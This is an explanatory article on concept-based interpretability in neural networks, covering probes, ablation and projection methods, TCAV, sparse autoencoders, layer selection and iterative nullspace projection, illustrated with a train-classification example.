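# Testing what a neural network represents by removing and inserting human-defined concepts

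## What does it mean to say that a network represents a concept?

Concept-based interpretability is a branch of AI research that starts from a property people already have a name for, such as "has a passenger car", and looks for the parts of a trained neural network that correspond to it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with reverse engineering, which starts from the parts and tries to determine what each one does. Finding parts that correspond to a concept is usually easier than showing that the network's output depends on them. To test for this dependence, researchers remove the concept from the network's internal state, or insert it, while the network runs and check whether the output changes.

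A neural network is a long calculation split into layers, and each layer consists of units. A unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (often one that turns negative sums into zero). The output is the unit's activation for that input. A layer with *n* units produces a list of *n* numbers, its activation vector, which one can picture as a point in *n*-dimensional space. Training sets the weights, and nobody assigns a meaning to any unit, but some units still end up matching human concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) describes units that respond to particular kinds of object in a network trained only to classify scenes. But many units respond to several unrelated things, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes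 concepts as overlapping patterns spread over many units.

*On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite, 2025) uses a set of computer-drawn pictures of trains. Each picture is labeled with the train's properties, and a list of written rules connects those properties to the train's class. Under these rules, any train with both a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train, and every war train is "type A". The network takes a picture as input and classifies the train as type A or not. "Has a passenger car" is neither an input nor an output, so if the concept exists in the network at all, it exists somewhere between the two.

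In an experiment, a concept such as "has a passenger car" is defined by positive example pictures, which show a passenger car, and negative ones, which don't. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite use 200 of each. This definition is workable, but it can leave the concept ambiguous. If the trains in the positive examples also happen to be longer, no method that learns from these examples alone can tell "has a passenger car" from "is long".

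### Reading a concept from activations

The standard way to look for a concept is to leave the network unchanged and train a probe, a small classifier that takes a layer's activation vector and predicts whether the concept is present. The simplest probe computes *w · a(x) + b*, where *a(x)* is the activation vector for picture *x*, and predicts "passenger car" when the result is positive. The weights *w* and *b* come from fitting the probe to the two piles. The fitted probe defines a flat boundary through activation space, with the positive examples mostly on one side, and *w* is perpendicular to that boundary. The vector *w* is called a concept direction because moving along it takes the activations from "absent" toward "present".

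Suppose the probe gets 95 percent of new pictures right. Whether the network then represents passenger cars depends on which of three claims we mean by "represents."

Saying that a network represents a concept can mean that the concept is readable, so that somebody with access to the activations could work out whether the picture has a passenger car. It can also mean that the concept is used, so that the network's later layers draw on this information when they produce the answer. The strongest meaning is that they use it in the way a person would expect, which in the train case means according to the rules. If no other rule already makes the train type A, a passenger car should change the answer to type A when the train also has a reinforced car, and should make no difference when it has none. A network that leaned a little toward type A whenever a passenger car appeared, regardless of the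 other cars, would be using the concept, but not according to the rule.

Similar distinctions appear outside machine learning. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) surveyed how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation. It distinguished states that merely carry information, states that carry it in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. Its example of information in an unusable format is the retina, whose signals contain the information needed to identify an object but require a great deal of further processing to extract it. Usability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what is extracting the information. This is the main argument for keeping probes simple, since a linear probe can pick up only what a later layer could plausibly pick up in one step, whereas a powerful probe may do the processing itself.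 Baker and colleagues decline to say which kind of state should be called a "representation". That seems right as a matter of vocabulary, but to explain why the network classified this train as type A, we need to know what information it used.

Whether a network uses a concept or the concept is only readable from its activations matters in practice. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a classifier scores well on holiday photographs but will presumably do badly on fish in water, and a probe that reads "fish" from its activations would not reveal this problem. The distinction also matters for agents, which are networks that choose actions. In a box-pushing game, for example, the concept "this box will be pushed left" might be readable from an agent's activations. If the agent's moves depend on that concept, we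 can read it to predict a move, and changing it should change the move. If the concept is only readable, the predictions are reliable only while the correlation lasts, though they can still be useful. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a monitor may catch mechanisms that cause deception even if it cannot distinguish them from features that recognise deception.

### Why readable does not imply used

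An example with two correlated properties shows how the claims differ. Suppose a network's only job is to detect reinforced cars, and a single unit in one layer does this, with an activation of 1 when the train has a reinforced car and 0 when it doesn't. Passenger cars don't affect anything in the layer. We then train a probe for passenger cars on 200 positive and 200 negative examples, where 180 of the positive trains but only 20 of the negative ones also have a reinforced car. The probe learns to guess "passenger car" whenever the unit is on. It is right for 360 of the 400 trains, or 90 percent, even though the layer doesn't respond to passenger cars. If each group had 100 trains with reinforced cars, the same probe would be right half the time, which is chance.

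*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports an experiment of this kind on artificial text data, using a representation constructed to lack the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the property that the network had learned, a probe scored about 50 percent, as it should. As the correlation rose, the probe's accuracy rose too, falsely suggesting that the representation contained the concept.

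Balancing the examples solves that problem, but a network's activations can also contain a property that its task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They restricted the training data to pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the answers. Then they probed the trained networks for tense on new sentences. For one architecture, the probe scored 82.8 percent, where chance was 50. The probe scored 82.9 percent when the same architecture was trained on an equally large sample of ordinary data with mixed tenses.

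The tense information came largely from the word vectors that the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the networks from random word vectors instead, the probe's score for tense fell to about 61 percent in that architecture, which is still above chance. In artificial tasks, they also found networks encoding a property even when it occurred in the data as pure noise. The networks are small and old by current standards, but the mechanism isn't specific to them. Information that arrives with the input tends to remain unless something in training removes it.

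The experiment shows that tense was useless for the training task and that a probe could read it anyway. It does not quite show that the trained networks ignored tense, since a network might respond to a property that does not help with its task. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this difficulty to the probe and the network being separate models, so the probe's accuracy does not show how the network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, goes further and does not count probing alone as mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues would keep probes as a source of hypotheses to test by other methods. This is more useful, because those methods need a hypothesis to start from.

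### Intervening

An intervention changes a network's activations while it runs, then lets the rest of the calculation continue as usual. If *h* is the part of the network up to some layer and *g* is everything after it, the normal output for picture *x* is *g(h(x))*. An intervention replaces the vector *h(x)* with another vector *v* and computes *g(v)*. The picture and the weights stay the same, so any difference in the output must come from how the later layers process the change.

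Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a circuit small enough to check by hand. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One gate outputs 1 if the first two inputs are equal, a second gate does the same for the last two, and a final gate outputs 1 if the first two gates agree. If all four inputs are 1, the first two gates both output 1, and so does the final gate. If the second gate is then held at 0, the final gate compares 1 with 0 and outputs 0, although the last two inputs are still equal. Holding the gate fixed cuts it off from its inputs but leaves its effects in place, so the test can show whether the circuit uses the gate's output.

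De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite do not simply paint a passenger car into the picture, because the network may misread the edited picture. If the output stays the same, one cannot tell whether passenger cars are irrelevant to the network or whether it failed to recognize the painted one.

The idea came from brain research. For over two hundred years, according to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (Lillian, Meyes and Meisen, 2018), scientists have destroyed brain tissue to find out what it does. Baker and colleagues cite the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain where damage impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities, and where electrical stimulation produces face-like percepts. Lillian and colleagues applied the destructive half of this method to a robot controller, and Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) applied it to image classifiers in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural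 Networks*. These studies removed units and then tried to work out what the units had been for. Other methods start with a concept. In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes as directions fitted to positive and negative examples. A small step along such a direction shows how sensitive a class is to the concept. From 2020, work on concept erasure produced methods meant to delete a named concept from a layer altogether.

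### What removal and insertion can show

Removal tests whether a concept is necessary for a behaviour. For example, the network correctly classifies a train with a reinforced car and a passenger car as type A. If making only "has a passenger car" unavailable to the later layers changes the answer, the answer depended on that concept.

Early ablation studies show that removing units is not enough to establish which concepts a network represents. Meyes and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with 94.6 percent accuracy, then switched off its units one at a time. Removing one unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points and ruined the recognition of most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. That unit mattered, but the damage alone does not reveal which property it carried. Removing another lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, with the largest loss among the 1s, and removing a third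 lowered it by only 1.4. Switching off two units together did more harm than the sum of their separate losses, which suggests that some units had been compensating for the loss of others. Lillian and colleagues found something similar in a controller that guides a metal loop along a bent wire. They switched off a tenth of one layer at a time. Each removal shifted the robot's motion in a consistent direction, but none eliminated its ability to perform an action. So if a removal has no effect, the network may not need the concept, or it may have a second copy.

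Removing a concept should also leave other concepts intact. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) tests this with made-up object categories. A "blick" differs from a "dax" in shape and from a "slup" in layout. After layout is removed, a network should still tell blicks from daxes (the test requires more than 75 percent accuracy on the properties that were not removed), but it should only be able to guess between blicks and slups. The networks in the study did not pass, and the paper concludes that their representations were not causal in the required sense.

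Inserting a concept tests whether it is sufficient to change the network's behaviour. For example, we can show the network a train with a reinforced car and no passenger car, and set the activations to what they would be if a passenger car were there. If the output switches to type A, the concept was sufficient, given everything else in the picture. In a train without a reinforced car, the same insertion should do nothing. A successful insertion shows that later layers can respond to the concept, but not that they do so on ordinary inputs, because the inserted concept may have a form or strength that never occurs naturally. Removal tests the concept's role on ordinary inputs more directly, but redundancy can hide the effect.

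### Whether a concept is used, and how

Even a clean removal leaves the strongest claim open, for a reason that *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states formally. The paper defines when a simple causal model, with a few variables that people can understand, correctly predicts what a large network does under intervention. For an ablation, the simple model needs three variables: the input *X*, the output *Y*, and a switch *Z* that records whether the concept has been erased. When *Z* = 0, *Y* is the network's normal output. When *Z* = 1, *Y* is a specified degraded output on inputs where the concept is relevant, such as wrong captions for pictures of dogs after "dog" is erased, and the normal output on all other inputs. An erasure succeeds if the network matches this model.

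No variable in the model stands for the concept itself. *Z* records only whether the concept has been removed, not whether a particular train has a passenger car, and nothing in the model describes how the presence of a passenger car combines with that of a reinforced car to give an answer. An ablation can therefore show whether a network uses a concept, but not how. Showing how requires a variable that takes the values "present" and "absent", and interventions that set it to each value in different pictures. The four-input circuit is a model with this kind of variable. For the trains, the test would involve inserting and removing the passenger car with and without a reinforced car, and comparing all four answers with the rule.

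Philosophers disagree about whether a state must be able to misrepresent a property in order to represent it. Harding proposed in 2023 that a state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state could misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last condition as too strong, arguing in part that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support reliable success within a particular task. The disagreement matters less for experiments, because inserting a concept deliberately creates a misrepresentation. For example, the experimenter can give the network the activations for a train with a passenger car when the picture has no passenger car. If the network's answer follows the activations, the experiment has shown both misrepresentation and use.

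A more serious worry is that the experimenter may have too much freedom in deciding which activations count as the concept. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a theorem that Sutter and colleagues published in 2025. Roughly, if the translation from activations to concepts can be arbitrarily complicated, then any network that solves a task and meets some mild conditions implements every algorithm for that task that could fit inside it. The claim that the network uses passenger cars according to the rule would then be true of nearly any accurate network, and we would learn very little about this one from it. The claim is informative only if we limit where the concept can be. Most researchers accept a strict limit, that the concept must be in individual units or along straight directions in activation space.

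## How is a named concept located inside a network?

After collecting positive and negative examples of a concept, researchers look for a part of the network whose activations distinguish the two groups. This part can be a single unit or a whole layer. A wider search can find concepts that no single unit represents, but it is also more likely to find a pattern produced more by the search than by how the network works.

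### Single units

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) traces the matching of units to predefined concepts back to Network Dissection, a method for image networks built from filters that Bau and colleagues published in 2017. A filter is a unit applied at every position in a picture, so its output is a grid of activations instead of a single number. Network Dissection compares this grid with the regions of the picture that people have marked as particular objects, parts, materials or colours.

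For each filter, the method collects the activations over the whole dataset and sets a threshold that only the highest 0.5 percent exceed. It then enlarges each picture's grid of activations to the size of the picture and marks the area above the threshold. The score for a concept is the number of pixels in both the marked area and the region that people labelled with the concept, divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over all pictures. If a filter marks 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 3,000 and they share 500, the score is 500/3,500, or 0.14. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04.

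That cutoff is less lenient than it looks, because large objects cannot score high. A filter marks only about 0.5 percent of all pixels, so a concept that fills 5 percent of them cannot score much above 0.1, even if every marked pixel lies on the object. This makes it hard to compare scores for large concepts such as "sky" with scores for small ones such as "eye".

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite need no outlines, only pictures with and without the concept. They compared three ways to score a unit in the train network:

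- The rank correlation orders the pictures by the unit's activation and measures how well the order agrees with the concept's presence. They take its absolute value, so a unit that goes quiet when the concept appears also counts.
- The accuracy score is the share of pictures that a linear classifier gets right when it sees only this unit. With one number to go on, such a classifier is just a cutoff.
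- The overlap score estimates the distribution of the unit's activations on positive examples, *f*₊, and on negative ones, *f*₋, and computes 1 − ∫ min(*f*₊, *f*₋). It is 0 when the two curves coincide and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

The scores can differ for the same unit. Suppose a unit takes medium values when the concept is present, and either high or low values when it is absent. The rank correlation will be near 0 and the best cutoff will classify about 75 percent of the pictures correctly, but the overlap score will be 1.

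De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite picked four concepts that matter for deciding whether a train is type A and four that don't. The table gives the average for the 20 units that did best on each score.

| Concept | Relevant to type A? | Rank correlation | Accuracy | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | yes | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Has a passenger car | yes | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Has a reinforced car | yes | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
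| War train | yes | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Has a long wagon | no | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Has an open-roof car | no | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Long freight train | no | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Mixed train | no | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

The rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.86 are close to the maximum possible when half the pictures have the concept. In that case, ties among the concept labels limit the usual rank correlation to about 0.87, even for a unit that separates the two groups perfectly.

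Even the low scores may be inflated, because the best 20 units were picked from about two million, and some units will score well by luck. If every unit guessed independently at random on 400 pictures, the best 20 would still average about 61 percent. Real units aren't independent, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that chance alone may explain the 60 percent for long wagons and the 61 percent for open-roof cars, though it cannot explain the 98 percent score.

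Single units predict the mixed-train concept with 84 percent accuracy, even though it is irrelevant to type A. A likely reason is that, under the dataset's rules, a train with a freight wagon, a passenger car and an empty wagon is a mixed train, so units that respond to passenger cars would partly predict mixed trains too.

To turn scores into a list of concept neurons, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite lower the cutoff step by step and stop when 15 more units bring no improvement. They judge improvement by setting the selected units to new values and checking whether the network's answers on validation pictures follow the rules, so the selection already relies on an intervention. This procedure selected 10 to 40 units per concept, mostly in the later, fully connected part of the network, with the more abstract concepts in that part's later layers. They chose the overlap score, which needed about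 16 units, compared with 24 and 26 for the other two.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes methods for locating a concept in a common form. The concept is a function that takes an image and returns the probability that the concept is present. A unit is also a function of the image, and the goal is to find a unit whose function is similar to the concept's. This definition does not restrict the search to single units.

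### Directions

Network Dissection scores filters one at a time, so it misses a concept that several filters carry jointly. Net2Vec, a method from 2018, instead fits a weighted sum of all the filters at each position. Probes on whole layers give a weight to every unit at every position.

The usual choice is a logistic probe, which turns the weighted sum into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*w · a* + *b*)). Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Layers often have far more units than there are training examples, and a probe can then usually fit any labels perfectly. Most researchers therefore penalise large weights and judge the probe only by its accuracy on new examples.

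The difference-of-means method requires no training. It averages the activation vectors of the positive examples, subtracts the average for the negative ones, and scales the result to length 1.

The difference of means and the logistic probe can give different directions, even with unlimited data. Suppose one unit outputs *c* + *n*, where *c* is 1 if the picture contains a passenger car and 0 if not, and *n* is the picture's brightness. A second unit outputs *n* alone. If brightness is unrelated to the presence of passenger cars, the group means differ only in the first unit, so the difference of means points along that unit. The logistic probe gives the second unit a negative weight, because subtracting its output cancels the brightness and leaves exactly *c*. This makes the probe better for detecting the concept, but its direction includes a unit that doesn't respond to passenger cars.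 The difference of means has an advantage for inserting the concept, because it follows the average change that passenger cars make in the units' outputs.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compared such methods on a network that recognises individual animals, using concepts that included an animal's age and sex. It compared them by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The logistic probe and a support vector machine, another trained linear classifier, had almost identical AUROC at every layer. Changing the penalty on large weights altered the AUROC by only 0.008 on average in the second half of the network, but it changed which training images contributed most to the probe. Two probes with similar scores may therefore depend on different training images.

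Probes can work well with only a few hundred labelled examples. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) trained five kinds of probe on eight image classifiers from six datasets. For concepts relevant to the classifier's task, accuracy began to level off at around 200 examples, and with 250 examples the probes reached 97.3 percent of their best accuracy on average. Probes for irrelevant concepts needed more examples and were still significantly less accurate. The single-unit table shows the same pattern.

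### The TCAV score

A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction *w* of a linear probe. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) treats this vector as pointing toward the concept only if the probe separates the examples well. Kim and colleagues' TCAV test uses the vector to connect the concept to the network's output.

As before, *h* is the part of the network up to the chosen layer. Let *gₖ* be the rest of the network, with the score for class *k* as its output, and let *v* be the CAV. For each picture *x* in the class, one calculates the slope of the class score along the concept direction, ∇*gₖ*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*. The TCAV score is the share of pictures for which this slope is positive:

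TCAV = |{*x* in class *k* : ∇*gₖ*(*h*(*x*)) · *v* > 0}| / |class *k*|

If a small step toward "passenger car" raises the type A score for 240 of 300 pictures of type A trains, the TCAV score is 0.8. Even a meaningless direction has a TCAV score, so Kim and colleagues also fit vectors to randomly chosen pictures and check that the concept's score differs reliably from the scores of these random vectors.

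Of the methods described so far, only TCAV and the choice of cutoff for concept neurons use the layers after the probe. But TCAV relies on a slope, which describes the effect of a very small change, and removing a concept is a large change. Suppose the type A score rises with the strength of the passenger-car signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays level. In a picture where the signal is 3, the slope is zero, so the picture doesn't count toward the TCAV score. Yet setting the signal to 0 would remove its whole contribution to the type A score. The TCAV score can also overstate a concept's effect, because it depends only on the sign of the slope. A concept that raises the output by a negligible amount in every picture gets the maximum score of 1.

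### Concepts without a straight boundary

Some concepts have no single direction. Suppose the concept is "the passenger car is at one end of the train" and a unit outputs the car's position, from −1 at the front to +1 at the back. The positive examples sit at −1 and +1 and the negative ones near 0, so no single cutoff separates them. If both ends are equally common, the difference between the two groups' means is also zero.

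Concept activation regions, a method from 2022, deal with such cases by comparing a new activation vector with the examples themselves. The comparison uses a kernel, a function that is close to 1 for two nearby vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart. Roughly, a vector belongs to the region if it is more similar to the positive examples than to the negative ones. A support vector machine learns how much weight each example gets. In the train example, the region has two separate pieces, one around each end.

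The method scores a class by the share of its pictures whose activations fall inside the region. Unlike TCAV, this score uses no slope and ignores the later layers. It shows that a class and a concept occur together, which might also be true of a network that never uses the concept. A region also provides no single vector to delete or add, which is one reason most intervention experiments still use directions.

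### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Unlike the methods above, which start from labelled examples, a sparse autoencoder learns from unlabelled activations. It learns a large dictionary of vectors and uses them to rebuild each activation vector *a*. It computes a strength for every dictionary entry, *f* = max(0, *Wa* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned, then adds up the entries in proportion to their strengths. Training penalises reconstruction error and pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few entries, called features, are active for any one input. Each feature has a direction, but researchers still have to work out which feature, if any, matches the named concept.

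*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that sets AI agents this kind of task in language models, includes a case where two features plausibly matched the concept of a cat. The agent, running Claude Opus 5, wrote contrasting texts and found that one feature tracked a string of characters and the other tracked the animal. In a task about filing income tax, one candidate responded to particular forms and another to the broader subject. Examples that all use the same word cannot show which feature matches the concept, so the labelled data matter as much here as they do for a probe.

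### Choosing the layer

A network may have dozens of layers, and a probe's accuracy can vary widely among them. In *Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) propose choosing the layer automatically, based on how informative and regular each layer's representations are with respect to the concept.

Using both criteria makes sense because they tend to change in opposite directions with depth. As *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) points out, a layer can lose information about the input but never create any, so the raw pixels are always at least as informative as any later layer. But pixels represent passenger cars very irregularly, and later layers can make the concept easier to pick out. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced these probes, linear separability rose steadily with depth. However, those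 probes predicted the classes the network had learned to output, so the final layer had to separate them.

Probes for other concepts often perform best at earlier layers. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) found that probes for the concreteness of a word's meaning improved quickly over the early layers of language models, did best in the middle layers and declined toward the end. For vision transformers, *Layer by layer, module by module* attributes the decline in deeper layers mainly to differences between the data used to train the network and the data used for probing.

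Researchers use several rules for picking a layer, and the rules need not agree:

- *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC, using a difference-of-means probe on each of 32 layers.
- *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) takes the earliest layer whose advantage over chance is at least 95 percent of the best layer's. If the best AUROC is 0.90, any layer from 0.88 up qualifies. The reason for stopping early is that probes on middle layers generalised better to new settings than probes on later ones.
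- *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) picks the layer where the average probe score on positive examples rises most steeply. Its argument is that a layer may be easy to read only because it retains a concept that formed many layers earlier.
- *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* settles on the layer where steering had the best balance between a strong effect and little damage to the network's performance.

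The last rule seems the most sensible for intervention experiments, because a high probe score doesn't show whether later layers still use the concept. The network may have stopped using it by the layer where it is easiest to read. One could also avoid choosing a single layer. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite compared five kinds of probe, including a "mapping network" probe that selects units from anywhere in the network. With the most training data, it was significantly more accurate than the other four in seven of the eight classifiers.

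### Concepts that form over many layers

The idea of a single best layer may be too simple. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) tracked seven concepts, including credibility, negation and sentiment, through the residual streams of 35 language models. Henry measured each concept's separation, which is the distance between the means of the positive and negative examples divided by the typical spread within the two groups.

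Separation often had more than one peak. Henry divides the network at the low points between peaks and calls each segment a Concept Allocation Zone. Each concept had an average of 2.20 zones per model. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, credibility had a moderate peak at layer 9 and a much stronger one at layer 45. The segments cover the whole network by construction, so finding a zone is not itself a discovery. Causation, for example, had a single zone in GPT-2 XL that spanned all 48 layers.

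Separation is also an imperfect guide to what a probe could read, as Henry acknowledges. Suppose the two groups differ by 1 in a single unit that is otherwise constant, while 10,000 other units each have a variance of 1. A probe could read the concept perfectly from that one unit, but the separation would be only 1/100.

The framework led to seven predictions, and the paper rates none of them as supported. For example, the middle of a zone was not the best place to remove a concept. The seven concepts also did not peak in a consistent order across models, although a larger companion study with 17 concepts found a moderate tendency toward a common order. The observation that a concept can become readable at several depths still holds.

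The direction that separates the examples also changes between the start and end of a zone. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, calculated the difference of means at both points for 17 concepts in 29 models. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular, averaged 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation noise alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97.

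"Rotation" is a slightly misleading word for this, because each layer adds to the residual stream. The difference of means after a layer is the old difference plus whatever difference the layer contributes. If the original difference stayed unchanged and later layers added a perpendicular one about 3.4 times as long, the cosine would be 0.285. The original difference may instead have disappeared, and the cosine is not enough to distinguish these cases. Either way, a direction from one layer may describe the concept poorly a few layers later, so researchers who intervene at several layers should estimate it separately at each.

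Henry also tested whether directions work better once they have settled. Directions tested just past a zone did better than directions from the separation peak in 341 of 493 cases. Compared with directions from other layers at matched depth, they did better in only 263 of 493, which is no better than chance. These results give some reason to look deeper than the peak, but none to treat the end of a zone as special.

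### Checking that the concept is in the network

A probe's accuracy depends partly on its own capacity to learn. Some researchers therefore keep probes simple, but *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes others who favour the most powerful probes, because a weak one underestimates the information present. A linear probe is the natural choice for planning an intervention along a direction. Whichever probe is used, its accuracy needs a baseline for comparison.

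Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed one comparison, for probes on text, that uses random labels. Each word gets an arbitrary label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe with enough capacity to memorise words will do well even on new sentences. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the real concept and on the arbitrary labels is better evidence that the network represents the concept than the accuracy alone. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) applied the same procedure to a network that plays the board game Hex. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes two related checks for language models. One replaces the activations with random vectors, and a sharp fall in accuracy means the probe was relying on information in the activations. The other uses a probe with far fewer parameters. If accuracy barely changes, the probe's own capacity was not responsible for it.

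Testing with random labels doesn't show whether the network made a concept easier to read, because the concept might already have been easy to read from the input. Training the same probe on the raw input tests this. In the comparison of eight classifiers, a linear model trained on the pixels identified the train concepts with 52 percent accuracy, hardly better than guessing, but reached 84 percent for traffic-sign concepts such as a red ground or a circular shape. An accuracy of 90 percent from a hidden layer would therefore be strong evidence that the train network had made its concepts easier to read, but only weak evidence that the traffic-sign network had.

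A concept can be easier to detect in the layers of an untrained network than in the raw input. The layers may contain many more numbers than the picture, and random combinations of pixels can happen to make a concept easier to separate, as *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* recognises. Testing a network with the same architecture but random weights shows how much of the accuracy comes from this effect, and only the improvement beyond it is due to training. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* keeps one property of the trained weights and randomises everything else, which helps to identify the property responsible for the improvement.

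A probe can pass all these checks and still have found the wrong concept. The probe that seemed to detect passenger cars in a layer responding only to reinforced cars would do far better than one trained on random labels, and probably better than one trained on raw pixels or on an untrained network. The probe uses information that is in the trained network, but that information is about reinforced cars.

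## How is a concept removed from a network's activations?

Once researchers have found the units or direction that carry a concept, they can overwrite that part of the activations while the network runs. They have to choose a replacement value, and no value simply means "no information", so the replacement can itself change what the later layers do.

### Replacing the values of units

Suppose a unit in the train network outputs 7 when the picture contains a passenger car and 5 when it doesn't, and that half the pictures contain one.

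Zero ablation sets the unit to 0 for every picture. This assumes that 0 is neutral, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be. The later layers have never received a 0 from this unit. Since 0 is further from 7 than 5 is, they may treat it as stronger evidence than a 5 that the passenger car is absent. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) also warns that an unusual zero can act as a strong signal.

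Mean ablation sets the unit to its average, which is 6. *Circuit Breaking* argues for this method on the grounds that the mean is the most general estimate of an unknown value. That works well for a unit whose values cluster around their mean. But this unit never outputs 6, so the later layers still receive an unusual value, though a less extreme one.

Resample ablation copies the unit's value from another picture, so the value is always 5 or 7. If that picture is chosen at random, half the time the value stays the same, and half the time it changes to indicate the opposite of what the original picture shows. Resampling therefore mixes removal with insertion. Resampling several units from different pictures can also produce combinations of values that never occur naturally.

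*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes the damage caused by losing information from the damage caused by a misleading replacement value, which it calls spoofing. Optimal ablation keeps spoofing small by replacing the original value with the constant that gives the network its best performance. The paper counts adding random noise as only a partial ablation, because the original value still affects the result.

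Whether components are ablated with zeros or with means affects the result. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) looked for the smallest part of a language model that could still do a given task, and had to keep more components when it ablated the rest with zeros than with means. The paper's explanation is that all components of a transformer write to the same residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can disturb later components that matter. Because zero ablation thus tends to overstate importance, small effects are more trustworthy than large ones. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a 2019 study that found mostly small effects when Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 attention heads (the components that move information between words) of the language model BERT.

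All of these methods treat a unit's whole range of values alike, even if only part of the range relates to the concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes suppressing a value strongly if it lies in a range that only the target concept produces, and weakly if other concepts produce it too.

### Projecting out a direction

A concept direction usually involves most of a layer's units, so ablating every unit involved would wipe out the layer. Projection removes only the part of the activation vector that lies along the direction. For an activation vector *h* and a direction *w* of length 1, the new vector is

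*h′* = *h* − (*h · w*)*w*

The dot product *h · w* measures how far *h* extends along *w*. If *h* = (3, 1) and *w* = (0.6, 0.8), then *h · w* = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) from *h* gives *h′* = (1.44, −1.08). The new vector has no component along *w*, because 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.

This is zero ablation applied to a direction instead of a unit, and it has the same weakness. If *h · w* averages 2 over all pictures, setting it to 2 instead of 0 gives (2.64, 0.52), a much smaller change. The plain projection might even give activations that the layer could not produce. If the layer's units turn negative sums into zero, none of them can output −1.08.

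After the projection, a probe with weights *w* gives the same output for every picture. A newly trained probe may still detect the concept along another direction.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, dealt with this problem by repeating the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
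2. Project its direction out of every activation vector. The vectors now lie in the classifier's null space, where its weighted sum is always zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and project out its direction as well.
4. Stop when a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the more common answer.

Each classifier's direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so for a yes-or-no concept each round costs the activations one dimension.

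"Null It Out" tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The concept to be removed was whether a word leaned male or female. A linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100 percent accuracy before the removal and 49.3 percent after 35 rounds. Ten rounds lowered the accuracy to 54.4 percent, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7 percent.

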